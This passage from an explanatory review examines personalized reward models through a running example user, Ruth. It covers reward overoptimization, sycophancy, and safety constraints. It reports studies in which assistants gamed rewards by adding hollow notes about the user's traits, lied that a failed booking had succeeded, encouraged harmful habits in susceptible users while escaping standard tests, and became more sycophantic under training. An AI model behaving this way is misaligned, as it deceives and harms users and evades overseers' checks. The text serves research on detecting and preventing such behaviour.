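Her comparisons also cover a narrow range of lengths. She chose three-sentence answers over five-paragraph ones. If the reward has a positive weight on brevity, and the brevity feature keeps rising as answers shrink, the model will score a three-word answer higher still. Nothing in her data contradicts that, because she never saw such an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey, describes this as a general pattern in which strong optimization pushes a policy toward outputs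 that were rare in the evaluator's training data. For those outputs, superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

Training one policy on many simulated users offers some protection. Suppose a trick fools only the simulated Ruth. If the policy serves 1,000 users and can't tell who is asking, the trick adds a thousandth of its value to the average reward, and the other 999 simulations may well penalize it. If the policy is trained for Ruth alone, the trick adds its full value. Averaging over users does not remove errors that all the simulations share, such as overrating friendly answers.

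### An assistant that learned to name the user's traits

*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports overoptimization in a personalized assistant. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a Bradley-Terry reward model that took the user's persona and the answer as input. The reward model was trained on verdicts from GPT-4o, which had scored answers from five language models.

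The assistant learned to end its answers with a short note saying that it had considered the user's traits. These notes raised the reward sharply but did little to improve the answers. For an assistant serving Ruth, adding "This answer reflects your preference for reliable sources" is much easier than finding a reliable source. A judge that gives slightly too much credit for phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning" makes only a small error on each pair of answers, but in training the assistant learned to exploit a similar error regularly. Training also made the answers much longer.

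#### Repair by written critiques

Zhu and colleagues replaced the reward model with one that writes a critique before it scores. Training then works as follows:

1. The assistant writes several answers to a question.
2. The reward model reads the question, the persona and each answer. It writes suggestions for improvement and gives scores from −5 to 5 for helpfulness, personalization and naturalness.
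3. The assistant rewrites its answers according to the suggestions, and the reward model scores the new versions.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the assistant on all the original answers and a sample of the rewrites.

The total score gives helpfulness a weight of 0.35, personalization 0.40 and naturalness 0.25. An answer to Ruth that scores 3, 3 and 4 on these would total 3.25. Even if the note about her preferences led the model to wrongly raise personalization to 5, the note's robotic tone might lower naturalness to −2, which would reduce the total to 2.55.

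The table compares three versions of the training. GPT-4.1 judged each assistant's answers against GPT-4o's, and the researchers statistically adjusted the win rates for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 51.8 | 995 |
| Critiques and scores, without rewrites | 59.5 | 409 |
| Critiques, scores and rewrites | 64.1 | 447 |

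Testing the two kinds of reward model on fixed answers would not have revealed this difference, because their 14-billion-parameter versions had similar scores on a personalization benchmark, 78.7 and 80.6 per cent.

The critiques may not be the reason the new reward model resisted the notes. It also learned from different labels, in which the personalization score is meant to penalize mechanical use of personal details. A plain reward model trained on those labels might have resisted the notes too.

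When Zhu and colleagues added half of the rewrites to the training data, choosing them at random gave a win rate of 64.1 per cent, while choosing those with the highest reward gave 57.0 per cent. They attribute the difference to weaker answers being useful as negative examples. The result would also fit overoptimization, because the reward model's errors may be largest on the rewrites it scores highest.

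These win rates came mainly from a model judge, GPT-4.1. Three human experts checked a sample, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.71 against 0.70). This is good evidence that the judge interprets a persona the way an outsider would, but no users judged the answers written for them.

Reward models that write critiques can also exploit the way their critiques are scored. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training reward models to write critiques that resemble people's. A model rewarded for covering the points people made wrote too many critiques. With a different measure of similarity, the model learned to repeat the same critique over and over.

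### Manipulating a simulated user

Notes about the user's traits are annoying but mostly harmless. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that the same kind of training can produce behaviour that would harm people. They trained Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained assistant, over repeated rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. There were four settings:

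- **Therapy:** users wanted support for habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** the assistant learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, even extreme ones.

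The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward these answers, and they acknowledge that most real people might not. They therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixed population, in which as few as 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background text described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in the susceptible users and give everyone else proper advice. It still did so when the text didn't mention gullibility.

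The targeting of susceptible users is hard to notice. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original assistant and the one trained with 2 per cent susceptible users.

A shared assistant has to infer from the conversation which users it can exploit, but an assistant trained for one person doesn't need to, because all its reward comes from a simulation of that person. Williams and colleagues therefore expect the effects to be worse with user-specific models, though they didn't test any. They also point out that an assistant trained on paid annotators' ratings usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

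The booking case is the closest to Ruth's. A simulated Ruth that can't open links will score an invented medical review as highly as a real one, so the assistant can satisfy her wish for sources by making them up without lowering its reward.

Two attempted remedies helped only in part. The researchers mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75 per cent of the total. This improved the assistant's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each training round, which often reduced the behaviour. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from it instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

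No real users took part. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly training on real feedback would have been very costly and, in settings like these, possibly unethical.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy can arise without a susceptible minority or a hidden tool failure. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training increases it. They considered prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and sorted the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. In the exact solution, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant factor, so agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones.

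Suppose Ruth writes, "Green tea cures high blood pressure, doesn't it?", and the assistant agrees 30 per cent of the time before training. If every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 41 per cent. Training with β = 0.25, which allows the policy to move further, raises it to 76 per cent. If corrections score half a point more, agreement falls to 21 per cent with β = 1 and 5 per cent with β = 0.25. Harder optimization therefore makes the higher-scoring answer more common, whether or not that answer is sycophantic.

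When scores vary among the agreeing answers and among the corrections, hard optimization can also reverse which group training favors. The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can outweigh corrections that score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

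Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong. They set λ just high enough to keep agreement at its original rate, which would be 0.5 in the green tea example. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting one is closest to what ordinary training produces. The mathematics is exact, but they didn't try the correction in training. It also requires a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality, and the assistant could learn to exploit that detector's errors as well.

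They conjecture that rewards will favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Nobody has tested this, but personal feedback usually does come from the person who wrote the prompt, as when Ruth rates answers to her own questions. If the conjecture is true, it could be one reason both fine-tuned assistants in PRISM-X became more sycophantic.

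### No study has followed one person's verdicts

No published study appears to have tracked one person's verdicts as an assistant is optimized increasingly hard against a simulation of that person. The evidence that verdicts improve and then worsen comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a reward model in place of a person. Gandhi and colleagues used human annotators, but the annotators judged how natural a line sounded, not how well it suited them.

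Suh and colleagues had real users compare assistants only after training had finished, so an assistant that gained nothing overall might have been better halfway through. Their study does suggest an inexpensive warning sign, because assistants trained with a role-playing model did much worse when the researchers paired them with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. A developer could run that test at several points in training and stop when the second simulator's ratings begin to fall, although the test would miss any error that both simulators share.

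Evidence from live products concerns whole populations of users rather than individuals. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes RLUF, a 2025 method whose reward model predicted whether users would react positively to an answer. RLUF produced a gain in live use, but it also created pressure toward reward hacking, which the developers had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

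A researcher could run the missing experiment with 100 people. They would fit a simulation to each person, save that person's assistant at five stages of training, and have the person compare each stage with the untrained assistant on 20 of their own questions. For one person at one stage, the trained assistant's win rate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, too wide to tell when the win rate peaked for that person. Across all 100 people, the margin would be about two points if the verdicts were independent, narrow enough to show whether the win rate starts to fall during training and roughly when.

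### Comparing the defenses

#### KL limits

The usual defense is to keep the policy close to the starting model. In the best-of-n example, stopping at six answers does this and gives the best result available with that judge. It is hard to know where to stop, because the judge's scores keep rising after the actual results start to get worse.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. DPO also needs a limit on how far the model moves from its starting point. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that with a weak limit (β = 0.01), all but one of the earlier methods it tested got worse as training continued.

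How much movement a reward can support depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further movement adds risk but no benefit. In their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the highest true score followed the predicted growth in M closely.

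Applied loosely to Ruth's 12 comparisons, the simpler formula would give a K of log 12, or about 2.5, which is the divergence of best-of-32. The fuller formula uses log(pM), where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is one tenth, the limit falls to log 1.2, or about 0.2, and she should choose between only two answers. These figures are far outside the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, and they ignore what a per-user method learns from other people, but they do show why narrow coverage calls for a tighter limit. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

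KL limits also protect better against rare tricks than common ones. If 2 per cent of the starting model's answers use a trick, a policy that always uses it has a divergence of at least log 50, or 3.9. If 20 per cent use it, the minimum is only 1.6. Assistants already flatter people often, so a limit loose enough for the policy to learn Ruth's preferences may also allow a lot of flattery.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) found that training raises the score much more easily with some users' reward models than with others'. The same number of training steps could therefore barely change one person's assistant but train another's past the point where it starts getting worse.

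#### Ensembles

Training with an ensemble uses the average or lowest score from several reward models. A response that one model scores too highly then gets little extra reward unless the others also score it too highly.

Training on the lowest score from several models helps with the gap in Ruth's data. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on brevity and sources all fit her first three choices equally well. A short, unsourced answer about magnesium scores 2 points higher than a long, sourced one under the first set of weights, the same under the second and 2 points lower under the third. A policy trained on the lowest of the three scores therefore gains nothing by dropping the sources. But the developer has to make the models differ on purpose, because models fitted to the same comparisons with the same penalty on large weights will all arrive at (1, 1).

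An ensemble does not remove errors that all its models share. For example, five language-model judges with the same stereotype of retired people would agree on the wrong answer. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues that Aouad and colleagues cite.

#### Certainty weighting

A developer can also give less weight to verdicts the simulation is unsure about. This works well for the wedding toast, where the simulation has no basis for a preference. If its reported certainty is near 50 per cent, the pair has almost no influence on training.

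Per-user reward models can do this more precisely. PReF calculates the uncertainty in its estimate of each difference between two answers, and currently uses that uncertainty to choose questions. The developer could also subtract the uncertainty from the reward, so that the policy is rewarded less where Ruth's choices provide little evidence. Some theory supports this approach. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained on the plain best fit can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

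Discarding doubtful verdicts doesn't help when the judge is certain and wrong. The trick in the best-of-n example always won, so a judge would probably report high certainty about it. Discarding doubtful verdicts would then remove many correct ones and leave the trick in the training data. Checking the judge's certainty on ordinary answers may not catch this, because training produces answers unlike them.

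#### Fresh verdicts from the user

The other defenses make better use of what the developer already knows about Ruth. Asking her again adds new information, which can include her judgments of the answers her assistant now writes.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that relies entirely on the user's verdicts. It generates a fixed pool of answers to one prompt (20 in the text tasks) and tracks all the preference weights that fit the user's choices so far. At each step, it shows the user the answer that looks best under the current estimate and the one that could beat it by the most under any of the remaining weights. The user's choice rules out some of those weights. The method stops when no other answer in the pool could be much better under the weights that remain.

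Each choice narrows the set quickly because UserAlign treats the user as perfectly consistent. If Ruth clicks the wrong answer, UserAlign may rule out her real preferences. She would also have to answer several questions for each prompt, which might be worthwhile for a wedding toast but not for a quick question about magnesium.

An approach that needs fewer of Ruth's verdicts is to train on the simulation and use her verdicts only to decide when to stop. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) similarly uses a small number of samples with known true rewards to set how strongly a reward should influence the answers. However, a small number of verdicts can reveal only large changes. If Ruth compares the new assistant with the old one 24 times, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 20 percentage points. She could confirm a severe decline, but detecting a drop of five points would take nearly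 400 comparisons.

Developers can also retrain the simulation on new verdicts, but Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots instead of removing them. Ruth has blind spots too. If she also rewards convincing links without opening them, asking her more often will only teach the assistant to supply more such links.

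## Keeping per-user rewards within common limits of safety and honesty

A perfect simulation of Ruth would reproduce her blind spots along with her tastes. Suppose she has been drinking green tea for a month, feels well, and asks whether she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets. The assistant could congratulate her and say the tea will control her blood pressure, or it could explain that it won't and that she should speak to her doctor before stopping. Ruth likes the first answer more, so an accurate simulation scores it 9 out of 10 and the true answer 5.

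Per-user rewards can also harm other people. If Ruth is angry with a neighbour and wants a letter accusing him of something he didn't do, a persuasive letter will please her, and her reward doesn't include the harm to him.

A developer who trains on per-user rewards also needs a measure that is the same for every user. This measure can be a penalty c(x, y), which is 1 if answer y to prompt x is false or harmful and 0 otherwise. The developer can subtract the penalty from the user's score, limit its average, or use it to reject answers before considering the user's score.

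### Subtracting a penalty

In a weighted sum, the assistant trains on

r_u(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

where r_u is the user's reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 3, the false answer about the tablets scores 9 − 3 = 6 and still beats the true one. Only a penalty above 4 reverses the order, and on another prompt Ruth might prefer the falsehood by more than that.

After reinforcement learning, the policy can still give either answer some of the time. Suppose the starting model gives the false answer 10 per cent of the time, and β, the weight on staying close to that model, is 1. Training multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(lead − λ), where the lead is how many more points the user gives the false answer than the other one. The table shows how often the trained assistant gives the false answer to Ruth, whose lead is 4, and to a second user, whose lead is 1.

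| Penalty λ | False answers to Ruth | False answers to the second user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 23% |
| 3 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Applying the same penalty for every user gives the least protection to the person who most wants to hear the falsehood. Rewards fitted to different users can also differ in scale, and a given penalty has less effect when a user's scores span a wider range.

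*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, illustrates the limits of penalties with an agent that loses 100 points for a collision but may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes an emotional-support assistant trained with a penalty for unsafe strategies in high-risk conversations. In theory, the unsafe strategies disappear only as the penalty grows without limit, and the paper acknowledges that with a finite penalty, the assistant may still use them in some high-risk cases.

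A huge penalty will teach the assistant to avoid whatever triggers it, including some true answers, because the penalty usually comes from a model that sometimes flags true answers by mistake.

### Limiting the average cost

The developer can instead choose how much cost to tolerate and let training find the penalty:

maximize E[r_u] subject to E[c] ≤ d

E stands for the average over prompts and answers, and d is the limit. The usual KL penalty still applies. To solve the problem, the developer turns λ into a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adjusts itself during training:

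1. Train the policy for a while on r_u − λc.
2. Measure the average cost of its answers.
3. Raise λ if that average is above d, and lower it (but never below zero) if the average is under d. Then repeat.

With a limit of 2 per cent on false answers in the tablets example, λ settles at about 5.7 for Ruth and 2.7 for the second user, so each user's penalty fits their own reward. This works only if the developer applies the limit to each user separately. If the developer applies it to the average of the two, λ settles near 5, and Ruth gets false answers 3.8 per cent of the time while the second user gets them 0.2 per cent of the time.

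The best-known method of this type is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains that Safe RLHF collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness so that annotators don't have to combine both in one choice. Annotators also label each answer safe or unsafe. Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero, so the cost model is trained with these labels to give it one, and an answer with a cost above zero counts as unsafe.

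#### Why an average permits violations

A 2 per cent limit on false answers doesn't require them to be spread evenly across prompts. Suppose two of Ruth's hundred prompts are about her tablets, and on those a false answer scores 4 points higher than a true one, while on the other 98 it scores 1 point higher. Ignoring the KL penalty, the policy maximizes its reward by answering those two prompts falsely and the rest truthfully, so it stays within the limit but misleads Ruth every time she asks about her tablets.

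Costs that can fall below zero make this worse, because very safe answers then offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is below a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

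They fix this by counting negative costs as zero. The average in the example becomes 2.5, which exceeds the limit, and λ now acts only on unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues tried this on a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit made the model no safer, but training with the new one reduced the number of unsafe answers. They concede that finding a policy that is safe on every prompt is "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

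Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit. The 2025 paper on high-confidence constraints adds a probabilistic guarantee that it does, but individual answers can still be unsafe. *Safety by Design* (2026) applies its safety limit to each action as it occurs, with a chance of violation that the developer sets in advance, but it covers decision problems much simpler than writing an answer. The difference between limiting the average and limiting each answer matters most for jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get round a model's safeguards, because an attacker needs only one that works. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that jailbreaks call for guarantees on individual answers.

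### Checking the answer before the user's score counts

A filter avoids the trade-off. The developer first discards answers that fail the common standard, then uses the simulated Ruth to score the rest. The filter removes the falsehood about the tablets, so the true answer wins with its score of 5. It would still win if Ruth's score for the falsehood were 90.

Ruth's preferences still matter a lot after the filter is applied. Suppose the assistant also writes a true answer that congratulates her on looking after her health, then explains in two friendly sentences why she should keep taking the tablets. If that answer scores 7, it passes the filter and is selected by Ruth's own reward.

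In best-of-n selection, the developer only has to remove the failing answers and have the assistant decline or give a standard reply if none are left. For DPO, the developer can discard any pair in which the chosen answer fails, or reverse the pair if the other answer passes. For reinforcement learning, the developer can give every failing answer a fixed score lower than that of any passing answer. Because this penalty is finite, the trained policy may still occasionally produce a failing answer, so the check has to run again before Ruth sees the reply.

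The filter's reliability depends on the model that does the checking. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines safety hacking as an output that passes the learned check but breaks the true limit. Selecting by the user's score makes such outputs more likely to reach the user. Suppose 10 per cent of the assistant's candidate answers about the tablets are falsely reassuring, and the filter catches 95 per cent of those. Then 0.5 per cent of all candidates are falsely reassuring and pass the filter, and the simulated Ruth will rank any of them first. The chance that Ruth receives one is 2 per cent with 4 candidates, 8 per cent with 16 and 27 per cent with 64.

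### Evidence that personalization erodes common standards

These designs are needed only if fitting a reward model to one person can weaken its judgments of safety. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, as part of a benchmark of eight personalization methods. They took a reward model that was already good at recognizing safe answers and sound reasoning, trained a copy on each user's choices, and measured how far the copies' scores fell on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They call any drop a "personalization tax".

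On two of the three datasets, both with invented users, the copies predicted users' choices better but got up to 20 per cent worse at judging safety and reasoning. On the third, which has Reddit summaries judged by real annotators, the copies' ability to judge safety and reasoning stayed largely stable, but the annotators mostly agreed with one another, so there was less to personalize.

The invented users probably didn't want anything unsafe. In one of the two datasets, they differ only in how much expertise and detail they like in an answer and in the style they prefer, such as friendliness. The training probably overwrote some of what the reward model had learned about safety. This problem is different from Ruth's wish for reassurance and easier to solve, because a common safety check wouldn't deprive these users of anything they wanted. Dong and colleagues tested reward models, not the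 answers of assistants trained on them, so the size of the safety loss in practice is unknown.

#### Profiles and agreement

A language model can also become more agreeable just by reading about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to draw out unwarranted agreement. Each message came from an invented user and contained a claim the researchers had already classified, for instance as false or contested. A language model then graded whether the reply failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. The grader agreed with human labels about 92 per cent of the time.

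Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the match between profile and message mattered, not just the extra text. The rise was only 2.42 points when a long conversation about science came between the profile and the message.

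For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students sent a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's chats or a memory profile based on them, followed by a request for advice adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

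| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with memory profile | Change with full chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | not significant | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The last two rows show that a profile doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Llama 4 Scout also became more agreeable after conversations unrelated to the student, which suggests that the length of the context caused part of the increase. For the other models, Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile mattered more than the facts in it. The students hadn't lived through the situations in the requests, so the study can't show how the models would have answered questions about a student's own quarrels.

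Both studies concern assistants that read a user profile, and a persona-conditioned judge reads similar text. If a profile also makes the judge more lenient, its verdicts will train the assistant to agree with the user. The model that checks answers for truth therefore should not receive Ruth's profile. Her medical history may affect whether green tea can replace her tablets, but her preference for short answers does not.

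#### Rubrics that reward agreement

A rubric can also reward sycophancy without anyone intending it, whether a user or a model supplied the underlying preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to lead a judge to reward agreement. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

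They then trained copies of a small Llama model with GRPO, one on each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the supportive rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points (before rounding), and the supportive copies had the higher rate for all 20 values.

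The effect is modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and the increase over a neutral rubric was only 2 points. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. But the gap was still growing when training ended, and a developer personalizing for a user who asks for "encouragement" could easily write the worse kind of rubric.

### Learning the limits from what everyone rejects

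Someone has to define the cost, and a developer may not want to write every rule by hand. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, propose learning the limits from ordinary comparisons by many different users. They assume that each person's reward has two parts:

r(x, y, u) = r_user(x, y, u) + r_share(x, y)

Each user's reward is the sum of a personal score and a shared safety term, which is −K for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. If personal scores always lie between −5 and 5, they can differ by at most 10, so when K is more than 10, every user prefers every safe answer to every unsafe one. With enough data, a pooled reward model will rank them that way too.

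Lin and Brown show that adding the pooled reward to the reward for a new task is fragile. The pooled reward also contains the majority's tastes, which may conflict with the new task, and the result depends heavily on how the two rewards are weighted. In Ruth's case, the combined reward would include the majority's liking for five paragraphs along with its dislike of abuse.

Their method combines behaviours instead of rewards. It learns a set of behaviours that each suit some part of the crowd, using an encoder like the one in variational preference learning. All of them should avoid what everybody rejects. The method then uses the new task's reward only to choose among these behaviours, so it can select an unsafe one only if the behaviours themselves contain mistakes.

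On six simulated robot tasks, weighted sums left 35 per cent of the safety violations that the task reward alone produced, averaged over ten weights. The new method left 2 per cent. When one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others, weighted sums left 45 per cent and the new method left 3 to 4 per cent.

The only test with language was tiny. Two simulated users ranked answers about birds, dogs and cats, and some answers had a harmful sentence added. An assistant trained only on a new ranking of the animals picked harmful answers 24 per cent of the time. The new method reduced this to zero, but it also substantially lowered the assistant's score for following the new ranking, from 0.95 to 0.75.

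A group of users can set common limits only where its members agree. Lin and Brown find that when users share a standard but differ in how much they tolerate, the common limit is only as strict as the most permissive user's. For example, if 999 people reject any insult and one person enjoys mild ones, mild insults stay within the limit. Random errors in the comparisons also weakened the limits in their tests.

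False reassurance is harder still, because people may not reject it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in existing datasets of human comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, when someone made an invalid moral claim about themselves or other people, people more often preferred the more agreeable answer, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the margin was −2.3 points. Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

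Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes rewards favour sycophancy more. The contrast between the two datasets fits that conjecture, though they differ in many other ways. Limits on flattery may therefore have to come from people other than those being flattered.

### Who decides

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, written before PRISM, divide the decisions among three parties:

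- **Tier One, the law:** restrictions that nobody can switch off, such as those on terrorist content, written child abuse material and threats of violence. They vary by country.
- **Tier Two, the provider:** further restrictions, and also requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis.
- **Tier Three, the user:** everything else, within the bounds of the first two tiers.

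Under this plan, Ruth could have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one. The tiers fit the technical designs fairly well. A filter should enforce the law and the provider's firmest rules, a limit on cost can enforce softer requirements, and r_u is the user's tier. The false answer about the tablets probably isn't illegal, so Ruth's protection from it under this plan depends on the provider.

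Providers publish some rules that users cannot override. Kirk and colleagues cite one for Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind assistant: "do not build a relationship to the user". A user who wanted a friendly companion could not have overruled it. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, rank instructions by authority. Users can change defaults such as tone, but neither they nor the businesses that build on the models can override the highest-ranked rules.

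The case for common limits is strongest where the user can't judge what she is getting. Ruth can't knowingly choose to be misled about her tablets, because the reassurance works only while she believes it. Her neighbour has no say in her reward. Kirk and colleagues also expect assistants that echo each user's views to deepen political divisions, which would harm society. Some of the manipulation that assistants have learned from simulated feedback would also have looked like good personalization if judged by the user's own ratings.

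But every limit reflects somebody's values. Kirk and colleagues, who reviewed the field in 2023, describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker" in which the preferences used to train an assistant typically came from fewer than 100 paid workers, mostly in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data. These workers were following a company's instructions, so a user who objected to the result could not appeal to anyone. Dong and colleagues, who measured the losses in safety, also see personalization as a way to move decisions about values away from a few organizations. Limits that seem neutral to a provider can restrict people with minority views the most.

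Much of the disagreement depends on the type of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label claims separately as false, contested, based on religion or values, or impossible to check from outside, which is a sensible place to start. A filter can reject the claim about green tea on medical evidence, but it has no comparable basis for rejecting an answer that accepts Ruth's religious reasons for forgiving her neighbour.

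Personal advice falls in between. The study of the students' chats used Reddit readers' verdicts as its standard for who was in the wrong. That is reasonable for measuring how a profile changes a model's answers, but using those verdicts to limit everyone's assistant would impose the morals of one forum. Jain and colleagues themselves say that some mirroring of a user's perspective may be helpful in personal advice, though inappropriate in political discussions. In personal advice, a provider could require the assistant to mention the other person's side and leave the verdict to Ruth.
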